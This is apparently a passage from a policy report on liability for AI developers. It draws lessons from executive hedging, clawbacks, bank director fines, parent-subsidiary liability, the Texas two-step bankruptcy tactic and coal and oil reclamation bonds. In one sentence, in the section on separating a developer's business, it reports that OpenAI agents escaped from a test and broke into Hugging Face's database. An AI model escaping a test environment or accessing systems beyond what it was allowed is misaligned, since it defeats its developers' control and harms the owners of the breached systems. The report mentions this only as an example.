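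These studies don't establish how common hedging was among all executives, because reporting was patchy and the details were often in footnotes. They also don't show that hedged executives ran their companies less carefully. Even so, the timing of the hedges is worrying for AI, because an executive who learned of a dangerous flaw in a model could buy a collar instead of delaying the release.

### Disclosure, bankers' bonuses and clawbacks

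American law generally lets companies decide whether their executives may hedge. Since 2019 listed companies have had to tell shareholders their policy, but a company may simply state that it allows hedging. In November 2026 the SEC proposed cutting other disclosures about pay, but its *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not list the rule on hedging policies for amendment.

The EU is stricter with bankers. Its Capital Requirements Directive makes banks defer at least 40% of the bonuses of staff who take significant risks, usually for four or five years, so that the bank can reduce them if losses appear. These staff must promise not to undermine this arrangement with personal hedges or insurance. The promise covers contracts with anyone, but a bank can't easily see what an employee has signed with another bank.

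Under the SEC's Rule 10D-1, a listed American company that corrects its accounts must take back any bonus pay that its executives would not have earned on the correct figures, even if they did nothing wrong. For example, an executive who got $5m but should have got $3m must return $2m. Companies have had to have a policy for these "clawbacks" since December 2023.

The company may not indemnify the executive for the $2m. The National Law Review's *Has The SEC Conflated Indemnification And Insurance?* (2022) points out that the rule itself never mentions insurance. But The D&O Diary's *Insurance Implications of the SEC's New Compensation Clawback Rules* (2022) reports that, under the SEC's explanation of the rule, executives may buy their own insurance and the company may not pay for it or reimburse them.

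The ban might be easy to get around, since a company could raise an executive's salary by roughly the cost of the premium and it would be difficult to prove why. A lawyer quoted in *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (2023) reads the ban as also stopping the company from paying an executive's legal costs in a clawback dispute.

Rule 10D-1 would do little about AI accidents, because it applies only when a company corrects its accounts, and a developer could cause a disaster while its accounts were accurate.

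### Fines on bank directors

American bank regulators can fine individual directors and officers, and the bank may not insure them against these fines. Banks used to add this cover to their ordinary liability policies and have the directors pay for that part, which Mondaq's *FDIC Bars Financial Institutions From Purchasing Insurance Coverage for Civil Monetary Penalties* describes as the usual practice. In October 2013 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, made clear that this was illegal. Its *Director and Officer Liability Insurance Policies, Exclusions, and Indemnification* says that a bank may not buy the cover even if the director repays the whole cost.

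The letter does not say whether directors may buy such cover themselves, but it seems to leave that possible, since it forbids only purchases by banks and their holding companies.

The FDIC also enforced the rule. The magazine Bank Director reported soon afterwards that examiners were checking banks' policies for the forbidden cover.

The FDIC does not object to insurance against ordinary lawsuits, and often depends on it. Between 2009 and early December 2013 it authorised lawsuits against 1,058 directors or officers of failed banks, and the magazine Bank Director describes it as aggressively pursuing their insurance money. The FDIC wants directors to pay fines themselves because fines are meant to deter, but these lawsuits are meant to recover a failed bank's losses, and insurers have more money than directors do.

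### Bans on the employer and bans on everyone

| Rule | Who may not pay | Who may still pay | Who could catch a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's ban on punitive damages cover | Insurers, under New York law | Possibly an offshore insurer, if no New York broker is involved | The insurance regulator, or a court if the insurer refuses to pay |
| EU rule on bankers' deferred bonuses | Any insurer or hedging partner | Nobody | The bank, if it learns of the contract |
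| SEC Rule 10D-1 | The company | An insurer that the executive pays | The SEC and the stock exchange |
| FDIC rule on fines | The bank and its holding company | Apparently an insurer that the director pays | Bank examiners |

The clearest evidence of enforcement comes from the FDIC and New York. An FDIC examiner can find prohibited coverage by reading a policy in the bank's files. Enforcement is harder for New York because the contract may be in Bermuda, so the state puts pressure on local brokers and insurers. This can make punitive damages wraps harder to buy, but it can't stop a foreign insurer from paying.

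Banning only employers from paying for the insurance is easier to enforce but may achieve less. Suppose a director faces a 1% yearly chance of a $1m fine and could halve it by being careful. Without insurance, being careful saves her $5,000 a year in expected fines. With flat-premium cover, it saves her nothing, whether the bank buys the cover or she pays the $10,000 premium herself. The narrow ban therefore preserves deterrence only if personal cover is hard to get, too expensive for most directors, or priced according to their conduct.

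### AI leaders whose wealth is in company shares

A rule about hedging shares could matter more to the leader of an AI company than a rule about insuring fines. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a developer worth $100bn and has $200m in other assets. The $100bn accident would make the founder's $10bn of shares worthless. The $300m precaution costs the founder $30m a year through the shares, but halving the 1% risk of losing $10bn is worth $50m a year. The founder therefore has a financial reason to take the precaution even without personal liability.

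Adding a personal fine of $1bn would make little difference. After the accident the founder would have only $200m left to pay it, so the fine would add at most $1m to the yearly benefit of the precaution.

A collar like the one above changes the result much more:

| Founder's position | Loss in the accident | Yearly value of halving the risk | Worth $30m a year to the founder? |
|---|---|---|---|
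| No hedge | $10bn | $50m | Yes |
| Collar on 30% of the shares | $7.3bn | $36.5m | Yes |
| Collar on all the shares | $1bn | $5m | No |
| Collar on all the shares and a $1bn personal fine | $2bn | $10m | No |

Once the founder collars more than about 44% of the shares, the precaution is no longer worth its cost to them. The average insider in the 2009 study hedged less than that. A collar on $10bn of shares would also be hard to arrange, because the bank would normally sell a lot of the stock to protect itself. But banks can offer collars much more easily once a company's shares trade publicly, and Anthropic has already filed to go public. Bettis and colleagues expected more hedging at newly listed companies, where insiders often have large holdings they have agreed not to sell for a while.

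Personal fines are more useful for smaller accidents. If an accident costs the developer $1bn, the founder loses only $100m through their shares, and a $150m fine would more than double that loss. Fines also matter more for managers who own few shares, such as a salaried head of security. Rules on who may pay the fine matter most in these cases.

### The risk of driving good managers away

People who oppose uninsurable penalties argue that capable managers will refuse jobs that carry them. The FDIC accepts part of this argument. It says liability insurance helps banks attract and keep qualified people, and it has warned that gaps in ordinary cover could make recruitment harder.

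Higher pay may not solve the problem. Suppose a manager with $5m in savings faces a 1% yearly chance of losing all of it, even if she is careful. Her expected loss is only $50,000 a year, but most people would want far more than that to risk ruin. Someone with no savings, or too much confidence in their own judgement, would take the job for less, so an AI company could end up with less careful managers than before.

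The managers who stay may be too cautious. A manager who would be ruined by an accident but gains little from a useful medical model may block the model even when its benefits far exceed its risks. Bettis and colleagues note that hedging can help, because executives with less of their wealth at stake may be more willing to take worthwhile risks. Excessive caution is probably a smaller problem at a company racing its rivals, where the founders gain a lot from releasing a model quickly. It could be a serious problem among salaried safety staff, who bear the blame for an accident but get little of the profit.

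Limiting uninsurable fines to reckless conduct would reduce both problems, because a careful manager would rarely have to pay one. This would work only if courts could tell recklessness from bad luck, which is difficult when AI safety has few accepted standards. Companies could still insure their managers against ordinary lawsuits, as banks do, and pay the legal costs of managers who turned out to have been careful. For founders, a limit on collars would be more effective than the fines.

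## Hazardous industries: subsidiaries that cannot pay

A company can get around a ban on hedging or insurance, without finding anyone to take the risk, by putting its most dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets or hiring a small firm to do it. Economists have looked for evidence of both tactics in American manufacturing and oil shipping, and Johnson & Johnson spent more than three years trying a related tactic in the bankruptcy courts.

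### When a parent company has to pay

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose what they invested in it but do not owe its debts. It lets people safely buy a few shares without watching the managers closely. A parent company that owns all of a subsidiary gets the same protection but has little need for it, because it chooses the subsidiary's managers. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, report that legal scholars use this difference to explain why courts sometimes make parent companies, but not individual shareholders, pay.

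Courts usually pierce the corporate veil only when a parent has abused it, for example through fraud or by ignoring the formal separation between the two companies. A parent can choose the subsidiary's directors, approve its spending and set its targets without losing the veil's protection. According to research that Akey and Appel cite, victims rarely, if ever, succeed by arguing only that the parent left the subsidiary with too little money, though they often make this argument.

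Suppose an AI company has $100bn and puts $2bn of it into the subsidiary that runs its model. The $300m precaution in the running example is worth taking only if the company stands to lose more than $60bn. So the parent would take it only if it thought a court was more than 59% likely to pierce the veil.

A parent can also be liable for its own actions. The Superfund law makes the "owners or operators" of toxic sites pay to clean them up. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a parent is an operator only if it helps run the site itself, for example if one of its own employees directs the plant's operations. The Court rejected the tests used by some appeals courts, which had treated a parent as an operator if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to.

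### Less spending on prevention after *Bestfoods*

The ruling gave parent companies new protection in the seven federal circuits that had used the broader tests, but parents already had that protection in the other circuits. Akey and Appel used this difference to study the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, comparing plants owned by the same parent in different circuits.

Plants in the affected circuits released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground after the ruling. They also became 15% to 17% less likely to change their production processes to prevent pollution. Output and employment did not change noticeably, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more production. Plants without a parent company, which gained nothing from the ruling, did not pollute more.

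The estimate for waste is shaky. Most of the records were zeros, and zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel analysed the logarithm of one plus the pounds released. On that scale, going from 0 to 100 pounds counts as much as going from 1,000 pounds to about 101,000. *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance* (Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw, 2022) shows that this method can produce estimates with even the wrong sign.

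They reanalysed the same data with a Poisson regression, which handles zeros directly, and estimated a fall of about 5% instead of an increase. But the margin of error ran from a 27% fall to a 25% rise, so the new estimate doesn't rule out the original one. Capponi and Qu (2025), in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*, also find that Poisson regression can perform poorly when data contain many zeros and vary very unevenly.

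The fall in prevention is more reliable, because Akey and Appel recorded only whether a plant had taken each kind of preventive step. They also used a yes-or-no measure for credit scores, and found that the share of subsidiaries with high-risk scores rose by about a percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. We would expect both results if parents had less to lose from a subsidiary's failure. But regulators may also have contributed, if they stopped pursuing subsidiaries close to insolvency.

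Most of the subsidiaries in the study already existed, so it can't show how often companies create new ones to escape liability. Research publicised by the Strategic Management Society found that each extra layer of subsidiaries in a corporate group was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions, but this may be because companies in dirtier businesses have more layers.

### Did big companies hand dangerous work to small ones?

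A company that doesn't want to own a hazardous subsidiary can buy the same work from an independent firm. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) studied the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, concentrating on hazards such as workplace chemicals that cause disease decades later. By the time the victims sue, a small firm may have paid out its profits and closed.

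Ringleb and Wiggins linked the entry of small firms into risky industries to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s. They estimated that the wish to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations across the economy by roughly 20%.

That is a very large effect to attribute to one motive. New federal workplace and environmental regulators began work in the same period and could also have changed which firms did hazardous work. A count of new firms doesn't show whether large companies closed their own operations and hired the newcomers. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a later study that compared state laws on toxic releases, found that strict liability made releases rarer and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown.

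### Oil tankers after the *Exxon Valdez*

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised shipowners' liability and let states set their own rules. Twenty of the 23 coastal states put no limit on shipowners' liability. Many in the industry predicted the big oil companies would leave shipping to small operators with old ships and little money.

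Instead, the big companies did more of the shipping themselves. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks 2002) finds that their share of the crude oil shipped within the United States rose from 28.8% in 1989 to 62.2% in 1990, and to about 67% by 1992. In Britain, where the law had not changed, the big companies' domestic shipments rose by only 12% in 1990 and then fell back.

Brooks's explanation is that a contractor with little to lose will be careless, and its customer may have to pay for the damage. In his example, an accident costs twice what the contractor owns, and the customer can't see how careful the contractor is. Hiring the contractor is worthwhile only if the customer has less than a 70% chance of having to pay the half that the contractor can't. Doubling the cost of the accident lowers that limit to 57%, because the contractor can then pay only a quarter of the bill.

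Oil companies had good reason to think they might have to pay. American courts can hold a company liable for a contractor it controls, or one it should have known was incompetent. Florida also made the owners of the oil liable, unless the ship met the state's financial requirements. One entrepreneur offered to buy refiners' oil and own it during the voyage, for a fee of 10 cents a barrel. But a New York court ruled in 1993 that a broker could be liable for a spill of oil it neither owned nor delivered.

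Brooks counts an oil company's subsidiaries as part of the company, which leaves a gap in the tanker evidence that matters for AI. After the law changed, many oil companies moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with unrelated names. Exxon Shipping became Sea-River, though Exxon denied trying to avoid liability. So some companies may have stopped relying on contractors while still shielding their main assets from liability for their ships.

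The change was also oddly fast. The big companies' share of shipments more than doubled in a year, but their share of the tanker fleet hardly moved before 1993. Brooks found a similar jump using a different list of operators, so the jump is probably not just an error in one list. But the data can't separate the effect of larger damages from the effect of a greater chance of paying for someone else's spill.

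Kahn warned of a similar effect in AI, where strict liability could push developers into their customers' businesses. That would give a few companies more control over how people use AI.

### Johnson & Johnson and the Texas two-step

Companies can also try to shed a liability after the harm has happened. Drugwatch (2025), a website about product lawsuits, describes the "Texas two-step", in which a company forms a subsidiary, moves its liabilities there and has the subsidiary file for bankruptcy. The name comes from a Texas law that lets a company divide in two and choose which part takes which debts. The bankruptcy pauses the lawsuits while the court considers a settlement, and the rest of the business carries on.

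Johnson & Johnson tried this with tens of thousands of claims that its talcum powder had caused cancer:

| Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|
| First bankruptcy, October 2021 | An appeals court ordered its dismissal in January 2023. Johnson & Johnson had promised to fund the subsidiary, so the subsidiary was not in financial distress. |
| Second bankruptcy, April 2023 | Johnson & Johnson replaced its promise with a smaller one, but a judge dismissed the case in July 2023 for much the same reason. |
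| Third bankruptcy, September 2024 | A judge rejected a settlement of about $9bn to $10bn in March 2025 and dismissed the case. |
| Settlement outside bankruptcy, July 2026 | Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay $5.5bn, provided at least 95% of the remaining claimants take part. |

The third attempt failed largely because of a 2024 Supreme Court decision about Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin. The decision bars bankruptcy plans from cancelling victims' claims against a company or person that is not bankrupt, unless the victims consent. According to the law firm Cadwalader (2025), Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary, Red River Talc, claimed an exception for plans that pay victims in full, but the judge disagreed.

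Johnson & Johnson (2025) then announced that it would fight the claims in the ordinary courts, where it said it had won 16 of 17 ovarian cancer cases in 11 years. It also took back about $7bn that it had set aside for the bankruptcy plan. The 2026 settlement covers the remaining ovarian cancer lawsuits. *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement* (Chapman, 2026) reports that a federal judge had ordered the plaintiffs a week earlier to show why their claims should survive, because their witnesses could not directly link the powder to cancer.

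The company offered less after the two-step failed, probably because the plaintiffs' case had weakened. It had also been willing to pay billions in bankruptcy. Bankruptcy was attractive mainly because it could resolve all the claims at once, including those of people who rejected the deal.

A developer that expected this tactic to work would have less reason to be careful beforehand. In the running example, a two-step that cut the bill for the $100bn accident to $55bn would make the precaution not worth its cost. The Purdue decision makes the tactic harder to use, unless the developer itself goes bankrupt.

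### What an AI developer could separate

The leading developers have different ownership structures. A non-profit foundation has controlled OpenAI's main business, OpenAI Group, since October 2025, when it owned about a quarter of the company and Microsoft owned about 27%. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. A separate trust elects some of those directors. Google DeepMind is part of Google, which is owned by the holding company Alphabet.

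OpenAI and Anthropic describe the foundation and the trust as ways to protect their missions. These arrangements determine who controls the companies and are not evidence of an attempt to escape liability. Still, if OpenAI Group could not pay for an accident, limited liability would ordinarily protect both the foundation and Microsoft. It would protect Alphabet less, because most of its wealth is in Google itself.

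A developer that did want to protect its assets could try to separate several parts of its business:

| What goes into a separate company | What victims might be unable to claim | What could defeat the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The service that customers use | Everything except the service company's own assets | The parent's staff train and monitor the model, so victims can sue the parent for its own mistakes |
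| The model and other intellectual property | The developer's most valuable asset | The company that owns the model may be liable as its maker |
| Data centres | Buildings and chips | Probably little, if the company only rents out computing power |
| Foreign sales | Assets in other countries | Foreign law may let victims sue the maker directly, as the EU's new directive does |

Some of this separation already exists for ordinary business reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so victims could not claim the chips. Under their 2025 terms, both companies also dealt with customers in the EU through Irish subsidiaries.

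Separating the model is harder. A chemical company can put a waste dump in one subsidiary and its patents in another. The dump is dangerous but worth nothing, so the parent loses little if the subsidiary fails. An AI model may be both the source of the harm and the main source of profit. If a subsidiary has $2bn in cash and a model worth $70bn, its parent could lose $72bn in an accident, which is enough to justify the precaution. If the parent keeps the model and licenses it to the subsidiary, the subsidiary is poor again, but victims can argue that the parent designed a dangerous product.

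*Bestfoods* concerned one pollution law, and courts might not apply the same test to AI. If they did, a developer would have trouble arguing that it doesn't help run a service that its own researchers update every few weeks. Some accidents could also happen before a service company was involved. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's database, for example, escaped from a test rather than from a product in use by a customer.

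Developers have one advantage over chemical companies because they can copy a model. A parent could give its subsidiary a copy and keep the original, so the parent would not necessarily lose the model if the subsidiary went bankrupt. But after a catastrophe, governments might ban the model or customers might abandon it, and the parent's copy would then lose much of its value.

### Making parents, lenders and shareholders pay

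The simplest remedy is a parent guarantee, a promise by the parent to pay what the subsidiary can't. In the first talc bankruptcy, the guarantee was so strong that the subsidiary was too rich to stay in bankruptcy, but Johnson & Johnson was then able to replace it with a smaller one. A law for AI developers would have to stop the parent from withdrawing the guarantee while the model could still cause harm. A guarantee would also add little for a company like Anthropic, which has no rich parent.

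A minimum capital rule would require the subsidiary to hold enough money to pay for the harm it might cause. For a rich group, this might only mean moving cash from one company to another, but regulators tend to set the amount too low. Under the Oil Pollution Act, a tanker's operator had to show wealth or insurance of $1,200 per ton or $10m, whichever was greater. That comes to $120m for a ship of 100,000 tons, whereas Exxon agreed to restore the Alaskan coast after the Exxon Valdez spill at a cost of about $2bn.

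Operators also found a way to delay complying with the tanker rule. A ship that changed operators was eligible for a new three-year certificate under the old, much lower requirement. Brooks reports that applications rose from about 124 in a normal month to 615 in December 1994, shortly before this option ended.

Under enterprise liability, a court treats all the companies in a group as one business. Prosecutors used this argument, among others, to hold Exxon's parent company criminally liable for the *Valdez* spill. If an AI group had split its $100bn between two companies, one with $2bn and one with $98bn, enterprise liability would put all $100bn at risk again. The group could respond by hiring an independent company to run the model, so the rule would work best if developers were also liable for their contractors.

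Lender liability would make a bank pay for harm caused by a company it financed. The bank would then have a reason to inspect the borrower and charge more for risky work, but it might also refuse to lend to safe companies it found hard to assess. American courts exposed some lenders to Superfund cleanup costs until 1996, when Congress protected those that stay out of managing the site. AI developers raise much of their money by selling shares, so making lenders liable would probably achieve less than making shareholders liable.

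*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), by the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman, proposed that if a company could not pay its victims, each shareholder would owe part of the shortfall in proportion to their shares. Suppose a developer with $20bn caused $100bn in damage. An investor with 1% of the shares would owe $800m of the missing $80bn, and one with 27%, as Microsoft had in OpenAI, would owe $21.6bn.

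Critics object that the shares would move to owners who cannot pay. With a 1% yearly chance of the accident, the investor with 1% of the shares would expect to lose $8m a year through this liability. A shell company with no other assets would expect to lose nothing, so it could pay more for the shares.

This would weaken the rule but not necessarily ruin it. The developer and its shareholders would together still have more than $60bn at stake as long as owners who could pay held more than half the shares. Founders and large corporate investors would also find it hard to sell big holdings without giving up control. But the managers might listen mainly to the shareholders who could not pay, especially if those shareholders had most of the votes.

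Shareholders could also sell their shares without giving up the profits. A pension fund could sell its shares to a foreign shell company and buy an equity swap, like the one Autotote's chief executive used, that paid it the same gains and losses. The fund would still profit in good years, and after an accident it could lose the value of the shares but would owe the victims nothing. A rule that made registered shareholders liable would therefore need to cover swaps as well.

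## Coal mines and oil wells: bonds posted in advance

A parent company can keep its money out of reach of a subsidiary's victims because nobody claims that money until after the harm occurs. American mining and drilling laws instead require companies to post a bond before work starts.

A coal company that digs up a hillside must fill the pit, regrade the land and replant it, which the law calls reclamation. An oil producer must plug a well once it stops using it. Both jobs come after the site has stopped earning money, so a company without a bond may prefer to walk away. Suppose the clean-up costs $80m and the company has posted a $100m cash bond. The regulator returns the $100m if the company does the work, and otherwise keeps the money and hires someone else. Doing the work therefore leaves the company $20m better off than walking away. With a bond of only $50m, it would save $30m by walking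 away.

### What the company has at stake

Under a 1977 federal law, regulators set the size of a coal bond by estimating what it would cost them to reclaim the mine themselves. They revise the figure as the mine grows or costs change. In 2017 Wyoming cut one mine's bond by almost $35m because fuel had become much cheaper and the mine could share equipment with a neighbour.

*Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes three forms of bond. For a $100m bond, they compare as follows:

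| Form | What the company hands over at the start | What it loses if it walks away while solvent | What the regulator collects if the company is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral bond | $100m in cash or other assets | $100m | $100m |
| Surety bond | A fee, and sometimes collateral | $100m, which the surety can claim back from it | $100m, if the surety can pay |
| Self-bond | Nothing | $100m | Whatever it can recover in bankruptcy court |

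A surety is usually an insurance company, but unlike an ordinary insurance customer, the coal company normally signs an agreement to repay whatever the surety pays out. Its parent or owners may have to sign too. Like a lender, the surety loses money only if the company cannot repay, so it studies the company's accounts and record before issuing the bond and may demand collateral if the company's finances weaken.

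A solvent company with a surety bond still has the whole $100m at stake, unlike a company with flat-premium insurance. If the bonded company becomes insolvent, the surety bears the loss, so the surety has a reason to act before that happens.

Sureties can fail as well. One that had backed $760,000 of bonds on four Alabama mines became insolvent, and by May 2017 the state had collected only $127,000.

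A self-bond adds almost nothing to a company's net exposure, because the company only promises to pay for work the law already requires it to do.

### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

When the federal mining regulator approved self-bonding in 1983, it noted that some companies were sound enough to be unlikely to go bankrupt. To qualify, a company needed a record of solvency and had to pass one of three tests: a credit rating of A or better, a net worth of at least $10m, or at least $20m of fixed assets in the United States. Its self-bonds could not exceed 25% of its tangible US net worth, so a company with $10m of such net worth could guarantee at most $2.5m.

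Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, three of the largest US coal companies, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with about $2bn of self-bonds between them. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* puts the total for all coal companies then in bankruptcy at $2.4bn, more than 60% of the $3.86bn of self-bonds nationwide.

The tests failed partly because they relied on past accounts. They also looked only at the company that applied, so a subsidiary could qualify even if its parent was in trouble and might drain the subsidiary's assets. And a state regulator might not know how much a company had already self-bonded in other states.

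It was also hard for regulators to act once a company had failed the tests. The rules required the company to find another kind of bond or to stop mining and reclaim the site, and either could push it closer to bankruptcy. In 2015 Wyoming ordered one company to replace a $411m self-bond. The company went bankrupt before doing so, and the state let it keep mining with no valid bond, reasoning that it was more likely to pay for the clean-up if it kept operating. Wyoming got a priority claim worth $61m, about 15% of the self-bond, in case the company was liquidated. The company replaced the bond about 17 months after the order.

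The outcome was better than many people feared. By October 2017, all three big companies had left or were leaving bankruptcy, and had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to. A spokesman for the National Mining Association told Courthouse News that GAO had not cited any self-bonded company that defaulted on its reclamation. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the promises were sound. The companies probably found new bonds because they needed permits to keep mining. If they had closed, the states would have had to claim the money in bankruptcy court.

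The outcome was much worse for the benefits that coal companies owe to miners with black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. Regulators let some companies insure themselves against these debts. When Alpha went bankrupt, it had posted $12m of collateral, and a federal fund became responsible for an estimated $494m of benefits. GAO later reported that Alpha and two other bankrupt companies had together posted $27.4m against $865m of benefits.

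In May 2016 the head of the federal mining regulator recommended that states accept no new self-bonds (Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines' Self-Bonding*, 2016). The agency issued this as formal advice in August but later withdrew it. GAO then urged Congress to abolish self-bonding, noting that coal mining was the only energy or mining activity it had reviewed where it was still allowed. By then self-bonds had fallen to about $1.2bn.

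Coal companies became unable to pay when demand for coal fell, which was also when their mines were most likely to close. A self-bond from an AI developer could fail in a similar way, because an AI catastrophe could destroy the developer's value just when it had to pay.

### Texas makes every oil producer post a bond

Texas provides better evidence that bonds can change behaviour. In 2001 it passed a law requiring all oil and gas producers to post bonds. Before then, producers with acceptable records had mostly been exempt. From March 2002, each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The state had already assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when to comply, and by February 2003 the rule covered everyone. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used this timing to measure the law's effects.

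Many small producers left the industry:

| Year, from March to February | Smallest fifth of producers leaving | Largest fifth leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2001, before the rule | 16.5% | 7.0% |
| 2002, as the rule took effect | 28.3% | 7.1% |
| 2003, after it | 8.4% | 4.3% |

Departing producers also left fewer "orphan" wells, which are unplugged and have no active owner. The number fell from about 16 a month before the rule to about three afterwards. Violations of rules on water protection and well plugging fell by about a quarter across the state's leases, and by a third on the leases of the smallest 80% of producers. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrollably from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

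Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. In the year the rule took effect, the smallest 60% of producers transferred 12.8% of their most productive leases, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years. These figures exclude transfers between related companies, so small producers were not merely moving wells to affiliates. Some expensive production stopped, and Boomhower thinks the social cost of that production may have exceeded its benefit. Shavell's model of judgment-proof firms predicts this result.

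The price of a bond probably explains much of the effect. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, premiums depended on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. The producers with the worst records left the market.

The evidence on orphan wells is strong, because Louisiana, which had no such reform, saw no similar change, and the other rules Texas introduced around then were mostly procedural. The evidence on blowouts is weaker. Boomhower could not reliably match half of the records to companies, so the estimate compares the whole state before and after. Measured against Louisiana, the fall in blowouts was 51%.

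The bonds may have prevented much more harm than they covered. Boomhower roughly estimates that an orphan well does $119,900 of damage, of which $109,000 is the risk to groundwater and only $8,600 is the cost to the state of plugging it later. The groundwater figure depends on strong assumptions and on a survey of what Texans would pay to avoid pollution. But if it is even roughly right, bonds that guaranteed the cheap and predictable work of plugging wells also prevented larger and much less predictable harm to groundwater.

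Texas still had thousands of disused wells in 2025, and its legislature was considering another bill to stop companies from abandoning them (Texas Public Radio's *Texas bill aims to prevent more orphan wells that spew methane*). Bonds are often too small in other states too. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds were below the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11 of 13 states. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts typical plugging costs between $20,000 and $180,000.

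Where bonds are too small, a company can avoid the cost of plugging an old well by selling it to a financially weaker company. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells were especially likely to go to low-revenue companies. Wells that changed owners kept producing similar amounts, but the new owners were less likely to plug them. A developer could similarly sell an ageing AI model to a company with few assets, unless the law kept the seller liable or made the buyer post a large enough bond.

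### Who should guarantee offshore clean-up?

A company that sells an oil lease in federal waters generally remains legally responsible for removing the wells and platforms that were there when it owned the lease. If the buyer goes bankrupt, the government can require the seller, often a large oil company, to remove them.

Producers and the government disagree about how much extra security the government needs as a result. In 2024 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which leases the seabed, issued a rule requiring more bonds. The rule applied to companies at substantial risk of being unable to pay for removal, as the law firm Liskow explains in *BOEM's New Financial Assurance Requirements*. The new bonds would total $6.9bn, according to World Oil's *Offshore oil and gas industry to foot $6.9 billion decommissioning costs*. The Interior Department, which oversees BOEM, justified the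 rule by citing GAO's finding that earlier practice could leave taxpayers with the bill.

In March 2026 BOEM proposed a replacement intended to "significantly reduce the amount of supplemental financial assurance", as quoted by the law firm Bracewell (2026). The reduction would leave companies with more money for drilling. BOEM took comments until 15 May, according to its *Financial Assurance Requirements for the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*.

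A coalition of producers supported the change, arguing in IPAA's *Coalition Offshore Financial Assurance Comment Letter* (2026) that the 2024 rule had ignored earlier law that already protected taxpayers from almost all of these costs. This argument is good when a former owner of the lease is rich. Such an owner also has a reason to demand a bond from the buyer, and may judge the buyer's finances better than an official can. But the argument fails for a lease that only financially weak companies have owned.

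Producers have also been fighting their sureties over collateral. In March 2026 a federal judge in Texas refused two sureties' request for about $105m in collateral from a Houston oil driller (Sine, 2026, *Insurers denied $105 million in collateral from Texas oil driller*). A surety is most likely to want collateral when a producer looks weak, which is also when the producer is least able to provide it. If sureties cannot count on getting collateral later, they will presumably ask for more at the start or charge higher fees.

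### Bonds for inventions with unknown effects

Regulators can estimate reclamation costs because they know how much land a mine will disturb and what it costs to move earth, but their estimates are sometimes wrong. Coal operators forfeited more than 450 bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the required work in about 52% of cases and fell short in 22%. In the rest, regulators had not yet determined whether it was enough.

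Long-term water pollution is especially hard to cover. Regulators cannot approve a mine that they expect to cause it, so the original bond doesn't cover it. If the pollution appears anyway, the mine may be near the end of its life and its owner unable to pay more. An AI bond could have the same gap. A regulator would presumably block the release of a model it expected to cause a catastrophe, so a bond based on expected costs would not cover one.

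The economist Charles Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, proposed a bond for exactly this situation. A new activity has some familiar parts, whose average cost a regulator can estimate, and some new parts, for which there are no records. In the simplest version of the scheme,

bond = expected loss from the familiar parts + worst believable loss from the new parts

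"Believable" here describes a judgement, not a probability. Perrings suggests that the Chernobyl accident made a meltdown at similar reactors much easier to believe in, though it may not have changed the calculated chance of one.

The regulator would revise the bond as evidence came in, which would give the company a reason to pay for research. The bond costs the company the interest it gives up on the money, which at 5% is $5bn a year for a $100bn bond. If research convinced the regulator that the worst believable loss was $80bn, the company would save $1bn a year. It would keep funding research as long as each extra dollar was likely to save it at least a dollar. The regulator could use the interest on the bond to pay for its own research. If the bond made the activity unprofitable, the company would have to do more research before going ahead, or give up.

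Perrings developed the idea further with Costanza in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (1990). *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system* (Cornwell and Costanza, 1994) describes a version in which independent scientists help the regulator set the worst case. The company gets money back only by showing that the damage was smaller than that, so it carries the burden of proof.

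Cornwell and Costanza tested the scheme with a computer game. Players ran a company for 60 simulated years, choosing how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At a random point between years 20 and 40, the game stopped charging them for damage after it happened and made them post a bond in advance instead. Players earned more profit per unit of waste under the bond. This is weak evidence, because the bond always came second, when players had more practice.

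The scheme would be difficult to apply to AI because experts disagree widely about the worst believable loss. If it is human extinction, no company could post a large enough bond, and nobody would be left to collect it. A regulator that accepted a smaller figure would have to choose it somewhat arbitrarily, and developers would press for a low one. Perrings expects company-funded research to understate the harm.

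### Who decides when the developer forfeits?

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) draws on research about workers who post bonds and lose them if they shirk. It identifies three limits: moral hazard, lack of cash and legal restrictions.

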